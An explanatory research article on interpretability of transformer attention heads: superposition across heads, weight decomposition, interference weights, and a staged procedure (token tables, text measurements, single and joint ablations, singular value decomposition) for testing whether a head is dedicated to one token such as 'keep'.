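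Whether a behaviour spans several heads also depends on how broadly we define it. In Adler's construction, the layer divides a large set of token pairs among heads to reduce interference. The behaviour spans every head if we count the whole set as one behaviour, but if we count each pair separately, each behaviour is in a single head and there is no superposition across heads. In GPT-2 small, "completing split words" likewise spans heads 3, 4 and 7, but we would have to examine particular words to find out whether they need more than one of these heads.

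There is currently good evidence that many useful descriptions of attention combine several heads, but much weaker evidence that a layer stores more behaviours than it has heads.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A study by Bushnaq and colleagues, posted one day after HeadVis, comes closer to the kind of example that Luger and colleagues asked for. Bushnaq and colleagues split each original weight matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to almost the whole matrix, rather than training new units to imitate a layer. Their training aims to find pieces of which only a few matter on any given input. The others should be removable in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage, without changing the output much.

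The model has four layers with six heads each. Its weight matrices stack the weights of all six heads, so one piece can extend across several heads. In the second attention layer, the method found 15 pieces in the query weights and 48 in the key weights, all spanning more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there.

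The researchers therefore tested how the layer attends to recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly at short distances, and do so in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the other query pieces made no visible difference.

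The heads mostly read from and write to different directions in the residual stream, so they aren't simple duplicates. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer bring forward more information about recent tokens than one head could.

This is causal evidence that one piece of the weights affects the same kind of attention in several heads. But the method may make the behaviour look more unified than it is, because the training penalty counts active pieces, and a piece that spans six heads counts only once. If six heads each had their own preference for recent tokens but all read the same signal from the residual stream, one query piece could cover all six. The layer also has a head that gives most of its attention to the previous token, so the behaviour is visible in a single head.

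Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling their result superposition. They reserve that term for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and note that this might not happen in general. To show superposition here, they would need to find more than six separate behaviours that share the six heads, and they analysed three in detail.

The decomposition is also approximate. With only the pieces that the method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces withstood about 20 steps of a search for the most damaging combination to remove, but after 160 steps the output was completely different from the original model's.

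Another of the three behaviours is much more localised and involves something close to a single token. One key piece responds to the word "it", with or without a capital letter or leading space. This key piece interacts with a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems", so these verbs attend back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The interaction is strongest in head 3, weak in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere.

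Head 3 still isn't dedicated to "it", because another key piece makes the same verbs attend to "there" and "here" in that head. The head also attends to some punctuation.

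## How to test a claim that a head belongs to one token

If a researcher suspects that a first-layer head is dedicated to "keep" as a source token, it makes sense to start with the weights, which take little compute to read, then measure the head's behavior on text, then remove the head, and only then try to decompose it.

### Reading the token table for rivals

The researcher first looks for other source tokens that score nearly as high as "keep" or higher. To find them, the researcher adds the bias that depends only on the source token to the head's token table, then ranks the source tokens within each row. If "keep" ranks around 3,000th in most rows, the claim is already doubtful. If "keep" ranks first and "keeps" second, the researcher can use "keeps" as the comparison in later tests.

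A high entry for a rival may serve no purpose in the head. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed how such entries arise in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, where they trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output, but the table connecting the 100 inputs to the 100 outputs has rank at most 20, so the unwanted entries can't all be zero. They call these entries interference weights. A GPT-2 head has the same problem on a larger scale, since its token table has 50,257 rows and a rank of at most 64.

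In that first network, the useful entries were all clearly positive. In a second network, which compressed 128 features into 16 numbers and had to learn connections of varying strength, useful and useless entries overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first compares each entry with the value it would have if the network had room for every feature. The second is based on whether removing the entry raises the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. If an entry would ideally be 5 but is 6, the extra 1 is interference under the first definition, but not under the second as long as the entry helps overall. Only the second is practical for individual weights in a trained language model, because nobody knows the ideal values. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

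In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer model trained on real text, with four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But on the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

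Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. For a weight w that feeds directly into a token's logit,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p)

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability that the model gives the token. If s is 1, a weight of 6 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00018. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.42, more than 2,000 times as much. In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second.

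The main findings for the whole model were:

- Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the entire range of sizes.
- Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.
- The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Among weights of moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.
- Nearly half of a random sample of weights helped at least slightly on average, so filtering out interference still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret.

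Large weights weren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand.

The "IN" example doesn't involve an attention head, but Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in the weights that determine where heads attend. There, an entry's effect also depends on the other tokens' attention scores. If "keeps" has an entry of 4 and gets 1% of the attention, removing the entry would shift less than 1% of the attention to other tokens. If "keeps" gets 60%, removing the entry would cut its share to about 3%. Even then, the head's output wouldn't change if the head wrote the same vector for "keeps" as for the tokens that gained the attention.

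A head that responds to "keeps" in real text is not strictly dedicated to "keep", whether or not the response is useful. Finding that a rival's entry is interference therefore supports only a weaker claim, that "keep" is the one token for which the response helps the model. The researcher can ignore a rival completely only if it never gets a noticeable response in the text the model processes.

### Measuring the head with and without the token

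The next step is to run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and count misses and false alarms. Texts chosen because they contain "keep" reveal the misses but may hide most of the false alarms. Luger and colleagues had this problem with the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. But many of the head's strongest responses in ordinary text didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. Similarly, none of the strongest examples for the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions came from a multiple-choice question.

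It is better to measure a response by what the head writes than by attention alone, because an attention sink can take most of the attention while contributing almost nothing. With invented numbers, a head for "keep" might look like this:

| Source | Average attention | Length of the vector written at full attention | Attention × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position (sink) | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
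| "keep" | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |
| All other tokens | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |

"Keep" gets 6% of the attention but accounts for about 67% of the total in the last column. The other tokens account for 22%, so this head isn't dedicated to "keep".

Text without "keep" is the harder test. The researcher can replace the word with an unrelated token and see where the attention goes. Replacing it is better than deleting it, which would shift the positions of all later tokens. In the first layer, the replacement changes the input at only one position, so the result is easy to interpret. If the attention moves to a sink and the head writes almost nothing, the head passes. The researcher should then repeat the test with the rivals from the token table, because a head that doesn't respond to "river" may still respond to "keeps" or "kept".

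Testing whether a head responds only to "keep" takes a lot of text because the token is rare. If the head has no false alarms (responses to other tokens) in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Suppose "keep" makes up one token in 5,000 and the head responds to every occurrence. If the head gives no false alarms on 15,000 other tokens, the false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 5,000, which would make half of the head's responses false. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of the responses are to "keep", we would need about 1.5 million other tokens without a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher.

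Even a head that passes might have little effect on the model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports on two first-layer heads in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Both heads concentrated their attention on a few sources to the same degree, but removing one had about five times the effect of removing any other head in the model, while removing the other had little effect.

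### Removing heads singly and together

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that replacing the output with zero can push the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal use. Using the head's average output instead reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The average works well for a head that is dedicated to a rare token, because it is close to what the head writes when the token is absent. The replacement then removes the head's signal for "keep" and leaves its background output unchanged.

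If the head is dedicated to "keep", removing it should hurt some predictions that depend on "keep" and have no effect on predictions that don't. The researcher therefore has to test texts without "keep" as well. In the toy model with a cancelling head, removing that head had an effect only when its token was absent.

A single removal can also be misleading when several heads contribute. Suppose the correct output competes with a rival output whose logit is 4, and that two heads raise the correct output's logit from 0:

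| Contributions | Logit with both heads | Logit with either head removed | Logit with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6, correct | 3, wrong | 0, wrong |
| 5 and 5 | 10, correct | 5, correct | 0, wrong |

In the first row, removing either head breaks the prediction, so each seems essential. In the second, removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each seems irrelevant, and only removing both shows that the model depends on them.

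*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The usual method starts from a normal run of the model and replaces one component's output at a time. It finds all the parts of AND and ADDER gates but can miss parts of OR gates. The reverse method starts from a run on an altered text and restores one component's normal output at a time. It finds all the parts of OR and ADDER gates but can miss parts of AND gates. In our example, restoring one head that contributes 5 is enough to beat the rival, but restoring one that contributes 3 isn't. Because each method can miss parts, Chen and colleagues combine the two.

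Neither pattern in the table proves superposition. The heads in both rows add to the same logit. If the rival's logit were 7 instead of 4, the heads that contribute 5 each would change from an OR gate to an AND gate, even though the heads were the same. Two duplicate heads could produce the second row, and two heads with separate, understandable jobs could produce the first. To show superposition, a researcher would still have to find more behaviours than heads.

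It helps to record how far the logit falls, not just whether the prediction changes. In the second row, removing a head lowers the logit from 10 to 5, which reveals the head's contribution. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some answers. Of those answers, 85.5% stayed the same whichever single head was removed, but single removals still reduced the original answer's lead. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% stayed the same, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

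A backup head that becomes active only after another head fails is harder to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Removing the three main heads that copy the correct name reduced that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

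Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement that examines one head at a time in the intact model. They instead measure the effect of removing each candidate with and without the main heads present, and check whether the effect is larger without them. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

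If the suspected "keep" head is in the first layer, removing it can't change the output of the other 11 heads there, because heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Any head that becomes active in response must be in a later layer, which simplifies the search. But another first-layer head could have been doing the same job all along, as in the second row of the table. Twelve heads form only 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations of any size, so a researcher could test all of them on a modest set of texts.

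Removal mainly tests whether a head is necessary. To test whether the "keep" head is sufficient within its layer, the researcher can leave it intact and replace the outputs of the other 11 first-layer heads with their averages. If the predictions that depend on "keep" persist, they don't require text-specific information from the other first-layer heads, though those heads could still perform the same function.

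### Splitting the head into parts

A head may pass all these tests and still have a second behaviour that rarely appeared in the sample. Splitting the head into parts is one way to look for it. If one part handles "keep" and the others do nothing useful, the case that the head is dedicated to "keep" is much stronger.

The parts must together reproduce the original head, which is difficult because of the softmax. Suppose two parts of a head each give "keep" a score of 3, while nine other tokens score 0. Each part would give "keep" 69% of the attention with its own softmax, but adding the scores before a single softmax gives it 98%. So the new heads that Luger and colleagues propose for splitting a polysemantic head would need weights that make up for the separate softmaxes. Each would also need somewhere to put its attention when its behaviour didn't apply.

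Singular value decomposition, the method that Cho and colleagues applied to Llama 3.2-1B, avoids the problem by splitting the QK circuit before the softmax. In GPT-2 small, it gives up to 64 parts. With u, v and σ for each part's query direction, key direction and strength, and ignoring the usual scaling, the score is

score(s,d) = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x_d)(v_k · x_s)

The query directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the key directions. The parts add up exactly to the original score, but this is true for any matrix, so it isn't evidence that the individual parts mean anything.

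In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this alignment occurs. They added an attention head to a toy model of superposition with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained the head to attend when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the QK circuit had one large component, whose singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 such pairs, with a separate component for each pair.

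They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the spread is slightly uneven. For example, if the spread deviates by 5% on both the query and key sides, their bound allows an error of about 15 degrees.

With multiple pairs, the features must also be nearly at right angles to each other, because singular vectors always are. In the toy model, training could move the features until they met this condition. Token embeddings are more constrained, because the whole network uses them and similar words tend to have similar embeddings.

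Suppose a head has two equally strong rules, one for "keep" and one for "keeps". Their query directions are at right angles, and their key directions have a similarity of 0.72. The decomposition gives one part with a strength of 1.31 that responds to what "keep" and "keeps" have in common, and another with a strength of 0.53 that responds to the difference between them. Neither part matches either rule. A researcher might call the first part a general detector for the word, even though the head has two separate rules.

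Equal strengths are a problem even when the keys are at right angles, because many different pairs of directions then fit equally well. Franco and colleagues gave their pairs different strengths. When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, each of the strongest pairs had its own part, while the weakest shared the last part, and the head could confuse them.

The features in a real language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the prediction that, if singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for the attention to any one token. They examined heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that help complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. In Pythia, one to four of the 64 parts were typically enough to explain why a token got more attention than the others. The effect disappeared when they rotated the directions at random.

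The parts that mattered most were often among the weakest, so a researcher who examines only the strongest ones could miss the "keep" part.

This indirect evidence fits the idea that the parts correspond to features but doesn't identify the features. It also concerns only the QK circuit, so even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the head writes something specific to "keep".

Bushnaq and colleagues' weight pieces are an alternative. They don't have to be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so the method could give "keep" and "keeps" separate pieces. It also chooses pieces by their effect on the model's output, which separates how active a piece is from how much it matters. For example, the query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" is strongly active on most of them, but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes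 before the verb.

Many of these pieces span several heads, so the piece for "keep" may extend beyond the head under test. Transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention can also suggest candidates, but their units are newly trained, so they are weaker evidence about the original head's weights.

With any of these methods, the researcher should remove the candidate part for "keep" and then, separately, all the other parts. Removing the candidate part should eliminate the response to "keep", while removing the others should leave it intact. Removing the others should also have almost no effect on text without "keep", and a larger effect means the head does something else too.

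### What each result allows us to say

The wording of a claim should match the strongest test that the head has passed:

| Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| "Keep" ranks near the top in most rows of the token table | The weights favour "keep" |
| In ordinary text, "keep" gets more attention than comparable tokens | The head prefers "keep" |
| The head responds to nearly every "keep" and almost never without it, even when close rivals are present | The head is selective for "keep" |
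| Removing the head changes predictions that depend on "keep" and few others | The model uses the head for "keep" |
| No other head, alone or in combination, does the same job | The head is the only one that handles "keep" |
| The head passes all these tests, writes something specific to "keep", and has no other part that matters | The head is dedicated to "keep" |

Some failed tests justify a different claim. If the head also responds usefully to "keeps" and "kept", it serves a group of tokens, and the researcher can repeat the tests for that group. If removing two heads together worsens predictions but removing either one alone does not, the heads back each other up.

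Even the claim in the last row applies only to one vocabulary entry in one trained model, and only for the kinds of text sampled, up to the tested length.
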